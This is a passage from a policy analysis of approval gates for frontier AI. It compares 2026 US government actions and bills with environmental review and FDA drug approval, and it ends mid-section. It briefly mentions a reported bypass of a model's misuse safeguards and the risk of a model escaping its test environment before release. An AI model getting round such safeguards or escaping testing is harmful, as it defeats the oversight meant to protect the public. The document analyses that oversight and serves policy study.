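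Americans lost access too, even though an export control restricts what goes to foreigners. A public AI service has customers all over the world, and US law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. A company that cannot check every user's nationality can be sure of complying only by switching the service off. An "is informed" letter, which closes some markets to a chip maker, can therefore have the effect of recalling an online model.

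The reported reason was that someone had found a way to bypass the models' safeguards against misuse. This could be a good reason, because if the case for releasing a powerful model rests on its safeguards, a reliable bypass removes the main evidence that the release is safe. But testers regularly find bypasses in leading models, and these bypasses vary widely in how easily other people can repeat them and how much dangerous help the model then gives. A regulator with a published standard would have had to say how serious a bypass must be before a model comes off the market. Without such a standard, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic's models failed a test that its rivals' models would have passed.

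The new benchmark was not due until August, so the department could not have used it to decide the matter. The department also acted alone, without the interagency review in which the Defense, State and Energy departments can normally examine an export licence application and object. It was not one of the three departments that the order had put in charge of frontier models (Treasury, War and Homeland Security). Companies have limited recourse in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from most of the usual law on challenging federal agencies.

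The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, severely criticizes the episode in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the secrecy and to the history between the parties. Since February the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court to designate it a "supply chain risk". A published standard would have protected both sides. Without one, nobody outside can rule out that this quarrel influenced the letter, and an administration acting in good faith could not show that it didn't.

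### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was ready to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. The company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities in advance. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners and told officials who was taking part.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change publicly with the words "Bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. He gave no date for general release but promised to work with the government to get there as fast as possible. The Center for American Progress quotes an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

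The delay was mild. Twelve days passed between the preview and the reported go-ahead, and selected customers had the model throughout. It matters more as a precedent, because this time the government acted before the public had access, whereas it had earlier recalled models that Anthropic was already selling.

OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but the Commerce Department had just shown that it could take a model off the market by letter, without warning. By refusing, OpenAI would have risked an indefinite withdrawal to avoid a short wait. A sensible company would have agreed even if it thought the request groundless, so OpenAI's consent is weak evidence that the review was voluntary.

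The preview had no announced end date, unlike the waiting period under a notify-and-wait rule. If officials had said nothing, OpenAI would have had to either keep waiting or launch against their wishes.

### The unpublished framework and the deadline for auditors

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Adam Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating developer may share its model with foreign governments. The last question affects countries such as Britain that test new models themselves. Conner also wrote the Center's analysis, so the two pieces are one critic's view.

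There are good reasons to keep part of such a framework secret. A published hacking benchmark could guide attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on it. Those reasons don't apply to the name of the official who decides, the length of the review or the rules for choosing trusted partners. A developer needs this information to prepare its evidence, and the public needs it to notice when the government treats two companies differently.

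The framework exempts open models, which anyone can download and run. The exemption helps academics and small firms, who would struggle with a classified review, but it is backwards for safety, at least for the most capable open models. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off in June because the model ran on computers under its control. Once thousands of people have copied an open model, its developer cannot withdraw it, so only a check before release can work.

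Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that in October the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early December the task force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

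No federal statute requires developers to hire such auditors. Like the request to OpenAI, the deadline presumably gets its force from what the government might do to a company that ignored it. Outside auditors could still help, because much of the evidence about a model has so far come from its developer. But a company can hire an auditor by December 31 without having finished an audit, and Selbst's doubts about private assessors apply here too. Whether the audits restrain developers will depend on who sees the results and what happens after a bad result.

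### Licensing without law, or cooperation on security

The Center for American Progress calls the whole arrangement a de facto licensing system. It accepts that no single step amounts to one, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them, all without explicit authority from Congress. In one of its hypothetical examples, about an election, officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner, leave out the Democratic National Committee and tell nobody, which nothing in the published order rules out.

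In the order, Trump describes a policy of "working collaboratively with the private sector" to strengthen computer systems. On the administration's account, companies share their models because they too want hospitals and banks to patch their software before criminals attack it, and the export controls were a separate response to a specific danger. This account has some merit. The Center's claim that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests goes further than the evidence. The reported reason for the June letter was the bypass of safeguards, and the government can hardly have been punishing Anthropic for staying out of a framework that did not exist until August.

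The cooperative reading fits the text of the order better, but events after 12 June support the licensing reading. For release, the order has none of the four features of an approval gate. The export-control letter supplied a decision-maker, a power to refuse and a ban, and because it existed, a request was enough to get OpenAI to comply. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing approval before release as the administration's current approach. The fourth feature, a standard that would connect a decision to an assessment, is still missing. Officials may well have studied GPT-5.6 closely, but nobody outside the government can say what finding would have led them to refuse it.

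The government also wants to use these models itself. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The director of the NSA, who decides which models are covered, also has duties under that memorandum. An official who wants a model for his own agency may review it more thoroughly because he will depend on it, but he may also be slower to release it to everyone else.

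The two sides disagree less than their language suggests about whether the government should ever stop a model. The Center wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict one, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Lawyers would still argue about whether the Constitution allows such licensing, but the government's power would be set out in a written rule.

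### Three bills that would write a gate into law

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that were before Congress at the start of December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests the model | What stops a release |
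|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced in the Senate | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Failure to meet federal standards; the Commerce Secretary can block |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Revised bill | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

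Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. It reaches the top of the six steps, so a model stays off the market if the regulator does nothing. The evidence would come from independent verification organisations. In September, Schiff had already called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

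Hashim and colleagues nevertheless judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest, chiefly because of how much it covers. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, which would cover the pre-market stage that the EU's AI Act leaves out. A company can use a model for its own research for months before selling it, and a model can escape its test environment before it is launched. CAISI could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research.

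The SAFE AI Act would give the government better evidence than MONITOR would, but MONITOR has the clearer default because someone would have to sign off before a model could be released. As Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI draft, a model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary may block it if it seems unacceptably dangerous. Because the Secretary would not be required to act, one who is busy or under pressure from the White House could let a doubtful model through by doing nothing. A bill that combined government testing and written standards with a ban on release until approval would be stronger than either.

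The SAFE AI draft has a separate emergency power. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes it in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), as a targeted authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". According to the announcement, the draft would also provide for civil penalties and due process. Under a standard like that, the Commerce Department would have had to explain in June why the bypass made Fable 5 an immediate danger. A company's protection would still depend on how soon it could appeal, and to whom.

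The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the recent pace of six releases in three months, developers would release about 36 models during that time. Until the other measures took effect, the United States could halt models but would have few of the standards meant to guide that power, which has been roughly the situation since June.

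The FRONTIER Act has changed most. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the original July version as a "visibility bill at heart", with transparency duties, independent audits, incident reports and an emergency power. It would also have overridden state law on three functions, which was part of its appeal to some supporters. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised it for avoiding "a fifty-state patchwork". The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined it, though Lori Trahan, his Democratic partner, says they are still talking.

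Without binding federal safety standards, the revised FRONTIER Act would require a government official to make decisions based on evidence that verifiers have no set criteria for judging. The verifiers might report that a model helps an amateur hacker a good deal, and the official would then have to decide whether that is too much. The current arrangement also lacks these criteria, although FRONTIER would at least give the power to block a model a statutory basis.

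Other drafts would give up more. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. Anthropic circulated its own draft, which leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called that draft weaker than FRONTIER and said it would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Any careful statute could do that to some extent, because officials can now act by letter without meeting any standard. Congress has to decide how much of that freedom to keep for real emergencies.

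None of the three bills is close to passing. They have only one Republican sponsor among them, on the SAFE AI Act. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which the Democrats will control. They will also need the signature of a president who, according to one of Frazier and Rozenshtein's sources, "just hates regulation", or enough votes to override his veto.

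## What environmental assessment shows about informing a decision and deciding it

Lawmakers have tried both procedural and substantive duties in environmental law. In the United States, a federal agency must study the harm a project would do but may then approve it anyway. In the European Union, an authority must refuse a project unless it is sure the project will not harm a protected natural site. In both systems, officials write much the same document, describing the project, forecasting its effects and discussing ways to reduce them.

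### How an American agency writes an impact statement

The US National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, covers projects that the federal government builds, funds or approves. The responsible agency first screens the project and can exclude routine work, such as resurfacing a road, from further study. If it is unsure how serious the effects will be, it writes a short environmental assessment to find out. Only a major action with significant effects needs a full environmental impact statement. About 99% of reviews end without one, according to *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the process.

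To prepare a full statement, the agency publishes a notice of intent and then a draft. The draft covers the project's effects, any unavoidable harm, the alternatives (including doing nothing) and any resources the project would permanently use up. The agency must ask other agencies, affected tribes and the public for comments, and its final statement must respond to serious opposing views. The agency may issue its decision at least 30 days after the final statement.

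An agency that skips the statement risks a court order, but once it has written one, it can go ahead with the project even if the findings are alarming, because the Act gives no outside official the power to refuse the project because of those findings.

### The ski resort and the deer herd

The leading case on this point, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), concerned a planned ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The U.S. Forest Service compared five levels of development, from none to a 16-lift resort for 10,500 skiers. It predicted that 31 of the 75 animal species it studied would decline within a decade, and that two of them, the pine marten and the nesting goshawk, would disappear from the area.

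The sharpest disagreement was over the state's largest migratory herd of mule deer, which wintered in the valley below. The Forest Service expected the herd to shrink by perhaps 15%, mainly because the resort would lead to houses and shops being built on private land. The Washington Department of Game thought the loss could exceed 50%. The Forest Service summarised the state's view in its statement and then approved a resort for 8,200 skiers, the second-largest option.

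Four organisations challenged the decision, and an appeals court agreed with them. It held that the Forest Service needed a developed plan for reducing the harm before issuing a permit, and that the agency had to analyse the worst case if it could not predict the loss of deer.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that Congress meant the Act to pursue its environmental goals through procedure, by requiring agencies to look hard at the consequences of their actions and publish what they find. The Act prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so an agency that has followed the procedure may decide that other benefits outweigh the environmental harm. The Court wrote that the Forest Service could have approved the resort despite the loss of "15 percent, 50 percent, or even 100 percent" of the herd.

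The Court also rejected the demand for a finished mitigation plan. An agency must discuss ways to reduce the harm in reasonable detail, but it need not adopt any of them. Most of the measures for Sandy Butte, such as zoning the deer's winter range and limiting wood stoves, were up to the county, and the Court thought it odd to make a federal agency wait for local officials to act. The agency also did not have to analyse the worst case. It had to summarise the credible evidence and evaluate the effects by accepted scientific methods. It therefore had to describe any doubt about the herd, but that doubt was not a ground for refusal.

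This was less reckless than it sounds, because the permit did not allow construction. The developer still needed approval of a detailed master plan, after further environmental analysis. The Court also pointed out that Congress had imposed substantive duties in other statutes. The Endangered Species Act, for instance, requires agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise a listed species. A legislature that wants an assessment to be able to stop a project can write a similar duty into law.

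According to HistoryLink, an encyclopedia of Washington State history, the developers abandoned the resort in 1995 for financial and logistical reasons, so nobody found out which forecast was right.

### How far courts now defer to agencies

*Robertson* left judges some room to decide how thorough an impact statement must be, and some judges reviewed statements very closely. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told them to stop reviewing statements so closely. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, had approved a line to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. An appeals court faulted the Board for not adequately studying the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other.

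The justices reversed by eight votes to none, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide Substantial Deference to Agencies* (2025) reports that five joined the majority opinion and three agreed only with the result. The majority said courts "should not micromanage" an agency's choices about the depth, length and detail of a statement if those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". An agency also need not study projects separate in time or place, such as the oil wells and refineries. The majority called the Act a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", a phrase that Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) identifies as the basis for the new deference. Courts need not always cancel an approval that relied on a defective statement.

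*Seven County* came a year after the Court stopped deferring to agencies on what ambiguous statutes mean. It concerns instead an agency's judgement about how much evidence to gather and whether that evidence is good enough. Under an American approval gate for AI, judges would therefore probably decide for themselves what a phrase such as "unreasonable risk" means, but defer to the regulator on whether a particular model's test results meet that standard.

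*Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* counts eighteen Supreme Court cases under the Act, all of which the environmental plaintiffs lost. They were the respondents each time, having won in the court below, so the lower courts were willing to delay projects over their paperwork even though the Supreme Court repeatedly told them that the duty was procedural. The count does not show how such lawsuits usually end, because the Supreme Court chooses its cases and often takes one in order to reverse it.

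### What the statements cost

The Council on Environmental Quality has dates for 1,903 final environmental impact statements from 2010 to 2024, or about 127 a year. It measures the time from the notice of intent to the final statement.

| Statements finished in | Share that took longer than two years | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | 79% | 3.5 years |
| 2017 to 2020 | 73% | 3.1 years |
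| 2021 to 2024 | 61% | 2.4 years |

The median for 2024 alone was 2.2 years. Congress set a two-year deadline in 2023, and 59% of the statements finished in 2024 took longer, though agencies had started many of them before the deadline existed.

A few reviews take far longer than the rest. Agencies finished 118 statements within a year, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years. The slowest reviews pull up the mean, so critics and defenders of the Act can quote different figures from the same data. For 2010 to 2018, the time from notice to the agency's decision had a mean of 4.5 years and a median of 3.5. The Council on Environmental Quality prefers the median because it describes a typical statement. A company deciding whether to invest has good reason to look at the mean as well, because it cannot know in advance whether its project will be one of the slow ones.

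The series can understate or overstate the delay that reviews cause. It leaves out statements that agencies withdrew or cancelled, so a developer who gave up after six years does not appear. It also counts time when nobody was working on the review, perhaps because the money had run out or the applicant had changed the design. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours strong regulation, reviewed the evidence and concluded that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay.

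Environmental impact statements are long. According to the R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, the median statement peaked at 490 pages in 2016 and fell to 312 in 2019, compared with a historical median of 397. The ski resort's statement in the 1980s had almost 150 pages and 12 appendices. Congress capped most statements at 150 pages in 2023, but appendices don't count towards the limit, so a cautious agency can move material there.

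### Whether publicity and lawsuits improve decisions

In *Robertson*, the Supreme Court gave the best-known defence of a purely procedural duty. Officials who must write down a harm are less likely to discover it only after spending the money. Publishing the draft also lets other people respond, as the Department of Game did with its own estimate. Without that estimate, the Forest Service's 15% would have been the only figure on record. The county learned what it would need to plan for, and the regional forester ordered his staff to work on reducing the harm.

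The resort he approved was still the second-largest version on offer. In this case, publicity produced better information and some conditions, but there is little sign that it changed the main decision. It is hard to establish whether that is typical, because nobody can observe which project an agency would have chosen without an impact statement. The Council's series does not help here because it measures time. Academic reviews generally describe environmental assessment's influence as modest, with far more projects adjusted than refused.

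Critics reply that lawsuits have changed the documents more than the projects. Dobkin argues in *NEPA Narrowed* (2025) that litigation has made reviews broader, more complex, slower and more expensive. Damien Schiff and Charles Yates say in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that some lower courts turned a procedural obligation into a powerful tool for defeating infrastructure projects.

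The R Street Institute found that agencies that took longer to prepare their documents tended to do better in court, while agencies with short timelines, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to face a lawsuit. This pattern is consistent with defensive writing, since an agency lawyer who knows about it has a reason to ask for another study. But the Forest Service also approves logging and ski resorts on land that many people care about, so it might attract lawsuits no matter how long it spent on its documents.

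Lawsuits are rare compared with the number of reviews. The government counted 94 new cases under the Act in 2011, when agencies made tens of thousands of decisions covered by it. Even a small risk of a lawsuit can affect how an agency writes a document if losing in court would set the agency back several years.

The defenders and the critics could both be right, since the threat of a lawsuit may make an agency take comments seriously and also make it write 400 pages. *Seven County* made agencies safer in court, so both effects can now be tested. Statements should get shorter if fear of judges explains their length, and agencies' answers to critics should get worse if that fear also made them listen. The Council's data end five months before the ruling, so they cannot show either change.

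### Approval only when no reasonable doubt remains

Article 6(3) of the EU's Habitats Directive protects a network of natural sites called Natura 2000. If a project is likely to significantly affect one of these sites, the authorities must assess it against the site's conservation objectives, such as keeping a heath suitable for particular plants and birds. They may approve the project only after establishing that it will not harm the site's integrity.

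In the *Waddenzee* case, the EU's highest court decided how sure authorities must be that a project is harmless before they approve it (European Court of Justice, *Judgment of 7. 9. 2004 — Case C-127/02*, 2004). The Dutch government had licensed mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a protected area of tidal flats where many birds feed, and conservation groups objected. The court held that an authority must refuse a project unless "no reasonable scientific doubt remains" about the absence of harmful effects, in the words of a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law.

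If the Methow Valley had been a European protected site with the deer herd among its conservation objectives, the dispute over whether the herd would shrink by 15% or 50% would hardly have mattered, because either loss would probably have ruled out approval. Even if the Forest Service had predicted no loss, a credible contrary estimate from the Department of Game could have blocked the permit, because the European rule gives the benefit of uncertainty to the site, not to the developer as the American rule does.

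Article 6(4) of the directive lets a government approve a harmful project for imperative reasons of overriding public interest if no alternative exists and the government compensates for the damage elsewhere. A government that uses this exception has to admit the harm, so the exception is harder to misuse than a generous reading of the evidence.

### The Dutch nitrogen programme

Nitrogen compounds from manure, traffic and industry drift through the air and settle on heaths and bogs, where they help common grasses crowd out rarer plants. Many protected sites in the Netherlands already received more nitrogen than they could tolerate, so an authority could rarely be certain that one more source would do no harm.

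In 2015 the Dutch government began a programme, the PAS, to make permits possible again. It planned to cut emissions and restore damaged sites, and it estimated how much this would reduce the nitrogen settling on each site. It then let new and expanding businesses use part of the expected reduction straight away. A single assessment of the whole programme supported the individual permits. Activities that deposited little nitrogen needed no permit, though some had to be reported to the authorities.

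Suppose a heath receives 1,600 units of nitrogen a year and the government expects its measures to remove 100. Today it grants permits that let new farms add 50. If the measures work, the heath ends up with 1,550 units, and both the heath and the farms gain. If they remove only 20, the heath ends up with 1,630, which is worse than before, and the farms already have their permits.

In November 2018 the European court ruled that the benefits of such measures must be certain before an authority allows a new activity, as the local news site Medemblik Actueel explained. The Dutch Council of State (Raad van State), the country's highest administrative court, applied that ruling in *Uitspraak 201600614/3/R2* (29 May 2019), a case about permits for six farms. It found that the programme's assessment did not provide the required certainty. The government had also counted measures it needed anyway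 to stop the sites from deteriorating, which it could not also use to make room for new pollution.

The court annulled the farm permits that were before it, but permits that had already become final stayed valid. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that more than 3,300 registered activities relying on the exemption now needed a permit after all, because the exemption had never been lawful. These businesses had done what the government asked of them, yet they were in a worse legal position than businesses with final permits.

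New permits also stalled for housing, roads and farms, and the government had to reconsider the planned expansion of Lelystad Airport.

### Dutch permits in 2026

Seven years later, the Netherlands has not solved the problem. A project's nitrogen still counts once it reaches 0.005 mol per hectare per year (Pascoe, 2026, *Dutch cabinet agrees plan to slash nitrogen pollution levels*). That is about 0.07 grams of nitrogen a year, spread over an area larger than a football pitch. Building work alone can exceed this limit, so a rule about heathland has held up housing.

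A gate for new projects also does little about existing ones. Dutch farms' ammonia emissions have fallen by 18% since 2019, and in June 2026 the cabinet adopted a €20 billion plan to bring the cut to 42–46% by 2035. Farms near the most vulnerable sites would have to change their methods, keep fewer animals, move or close. If voluntary measures fail, farmers face compulsory livestock cuts. *Farmers face livestock cuts as nitrogen plan falls short* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the national environmental assessment agency found the plan would fall just short of its own target.

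On 3 November the cabinet sent parliament a bill that would replace the current legal targets, which depend on how much nitrogen each habitat can bear, with emission targets for farming, industry and transport. The cabinet also wants to raise the limit for small nitrogen deposits from 1 July 2027, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet legt stikstofaanpak vast en zet steun voor boeren klaar* (2026), which would free many housing projects, and many of the businesses that lost their exemption in 2019, from needing a permit. The higher limit depends on the cabinet first finalising the targets and measures, and on formal rules to prevent nitrogen from rising in particular regions.

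The cabinet has learned from 2019 and now plans to make the measures binding before it relaxes the permit rule. Nieuws.nl's *Landsadvocaat* (2026) reported that the state's own lawyers advised that the plan offers a prospect of granting permits again, which falls short of certainty. Emission targets are easier for farmers to understand and control, but Article 6(3) concerns the condition of a particular site, and one heath can keep declining even if the sector meets its national target.

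The courts may settle this before parliament does. On 27 October the Council of State heard arguments about whether to put new questions on Article 6(3) to the European court, in cases about Schiphol airport and a dairy farm, according to the Raad van State's *Livestream zitting over verzoeken om prejudiciële vragen over Europese Habitatrichtlijn* (2026). One topic was whether a permit can rely on a measure that the site needs anyway. Darroch's *Courts asked to shut 130 farms for breaching nitrogen limits* (2026) reports that campaigners have asked regional courts to withdraw the permits of about 130 farms. The European Commission looks unlikely to ease the nitrogen rules for now. Its published plans for 2027 include no such change, according to the cabinet's letter to parliament, *Reactie op verzoek van het lid Markuszower* (1848.nl, 2026).

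### Which lessons carry over to AI

The Dutch rule on promised reductions applies almost unchanged to AI. Suppose a developer knows that users can get past its model's safeguards, and it proposes to release the model now and add a better filter next month. Under *Robertson*, the developer would only have to discuss the filter, while under the 2018 ruling the filter's benefit would have to be certain before approval. An AI gate should follow the 2018 ruling and count only safeguards that already work, because a released model can cause harm from the first day.

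The problem that followed the collapse of the nitrogen programme could also arise with general-purpose models. Hundreds of products may run on one model, and their makers will want to rely on its developer's assessment instead of repeating the work. If a court or regulator later rejects that assessment, the approval of every product that relied on it is in doubt. A law that allows shared assessments should state in advance which approvals would survive, so that firms that followed official advice are not left without valid approval, as the Dutch businesses that had only notified were.

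A strict standard must also be possible to meet. Dutch authorities could refuse permits but could not make room for new ones until emissions fell, and governments spent years looking for exemptions instead. If an AI regulator demanded more proof than any available test could supply, companies and ministers would probably look for exemptions too.

*Seven County* is a poor model for AI in two respects. First, the railway board could leave refineries out of its statement partly because other authorities regulate them. If an AI developer left out hiring software that its customers build on its model, in many countries no other authority would review that software before release. An AI statute should therefore list the later uses that a developer must assess. Second, the case for deference is weaker. Judges defer to an agency because it is a public body with expertise and a legal mandate, whereas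 a company that assesses its own model has the expertise but also a product to sell. Courts would have better reason to defer to a regulator's decision about the company's assessment than to the assessment itself.

The *Waddenzee* standard is harder to apply to AI. A protected site has a boundary and stated objectives, and ecologists can return to measure it. For narrow software, legislators can instead set a numerical limit, such as the four-fifths line, and a developer whose software meets it comfortably can remove most of the doubt by testing it on more applicants. For a general-purpose model, nobody can list all the possible effects, let alone remove doubt about each one, so the standard would either block every release or push regulators into ignoring it. It could work for a short list of named harms, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, if legislators also specify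 which tests count.

Publishing an assessment is effective only if there is a public that can challenge it. The Methow Valley had residents, hunters, a county government and a state agency with its own figures on deer. A camera network for one city's police has a similar public, so the process that Reisman and colleagues proposed for public agencies could plausibly work there. Applicants whom the ranking software rejects in forty countries do not know one another, and none of them can calculate a selection rate. If lawmakers want publication to have the same effect for such a product as it had in the Methow Valley, they will have to give some outside body the access and money to produce competing figures.

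## What drug approval shows about refusing a product until it is proven

An American company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has found it safe and effective. The company must supply the proof, and if the FDA does nothing, the drug stays off the market. The agency has worked this way since 1962, so researchers have had decades to count the errors of a gate at the top of the six steps.

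### From first trial to approval letter

Before testing a new drug on people, a company sends the FDA its animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. The company may begin the trial after 30 days unless the FDA objects, so this stage is a notify-and-wait rule. The agency can also halt a trial that has already started.

The trials usually run in three phases. In Phase I, the company gives the drug to a few dozen people, mostly healthy, to look for toxic effects and find a tolerable dose. In Phase II, it tries the drug on up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to help. Phase III tests effectiveness in a larger group, often 300 to 3,000 patients. The company usually assigns patients at random to get either the new drug or a comparison, which is a placebo or an existing treatment, so the groups should differ only in their treatment. If one group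 then does much better, the drug is the likely reason.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains that the FDA sees trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the drug company. The company would therefore struggle to run ten trials and report only the best one, whereas the maker of the ranking software could do this with its bias tests.

After Phase III, the company submits its data in an application for approval. FDA doctors, statisticians and chemists review the evidence, and inspectors may visit factories and trial sites. The agency aims to decide within ten months, or six for a "priority" drug that promises a significant improvement on existing treatments. For most entirely new drugs, this period now starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete.

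The FDA may also ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the drug in public and vote on it, but the vote does not bind the agency. In June, *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported concern among FDA staff that job cuts were slowing these meetings.

The process ends with an approval letter or a "complete response letter", which refuses approval and gives reasons, such as doubts about safety, effectiveness or manufacturing. The company can fix the problem and try again. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 decision letters, according to the newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. Other companies can learn from these letters why applications fail. AI developers have no comparable record of the government's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

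### How thalidomide changed the burden of proof

Until 1962, a 1938 law required drug makers to show only that their drugs were safe, and an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more. Each new submission restarted the FDA's 60-day review period. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but only a small number in the United States, where the company had given it to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials.

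Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required drug makers to prove effectiveness with "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies and tightened control over human trials. The amendments also banned the sale of a new drug until the FDA approved it, replacing the rule that let a drug go on sale by default after 60 days. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the old rule by being unusually persistent, but under the new law a drug could no longer go on sale because a less persistent reviewer ran out of time.

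The 1962 amendments did not directly address the failure that prompted them. Thalidomide's main problem was safety, which the law already covered, while the largest new burden on companies was to prove effectiveness. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* notes that the FDA was still reviewing the drug when the harm came to light and might well have approved it eventually. It quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide out. Rats and mice, the usual test animals, mostly fail to show the birth defects, and an approval gate can stop only the harms its tests can detect, whoever bears the burden of proof.

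### Companies pay for their own review

Taxes originally paid for the FDA's drug reviews, which companies and patient groups complained took too long. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay a fee with each application, and the FDA promises in return to decide 90% of applications on time. The fee for a new drug with clinical data now exceeds $4 million.

The fees helped pay for more reviewers. Staff at the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005 (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*). KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

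A regulator funded by fees depends on the companies that pay them. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) says that fees give the FDA adequate resources, but objects that the agency must regularly submit its budgets to these companies, which gives them leverage over it.

AI labs could have more leverage over their regulator than drug companies have over the FDA. Hundreds of companies pay drug fees, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. If those labs funded their own regulator, each would supply about a fifth of its income. Congress could reduce the problem by setting the fee in law and keeping the labs out of budget negotiations. The regulator would still need money from somewhere, because an office like the EU's, with 36 evaluators, could not examine models as thoroughly as the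 FDA examines drugs.

### How often approved drugs turn out to have problems

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. The median follow-up was 11.7 years. The study looked for three signs of safety problems after approval: withdrawal from the market, a new boxed warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label) and a public safety communication from the FDA.

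Thirty-two percent of the products had at least one such event. There were 123 events in all: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals.

A boxed warning usually leaves a drug on sale and tells doctors which patients should avoid it, so it does not by itself show that the approval was wrong. Only the three withdrawals, about 1% of the products, look like clear cases of wrongful approval, and some of those drugs may have seemed worth their risks on the evidence available at the time. The 1% figure fits the longer record, since fewer than 2% of the drugs approved between 1950 and 2011 later came off the market, according to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*.

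The trials are too small and too short to reveal every risk. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 5,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has only an 18% chance of including even one case. If a million people then take the drug, about 200 will suffer liver failure.

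The gap between the scale of testing and the scale of use is wider for a popular AI model than for a drug. If a dangerous failure occurs in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of missing it, yet a service handling 100 million conversations a day will produce about 100 such failures daily. Developers can narrow the gap by deliberately searching for failures, which is cheaper and less dangerous with software than with patients. They still need a way to collect reports of failures after release and act on them.

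### Approvals just before the deadline

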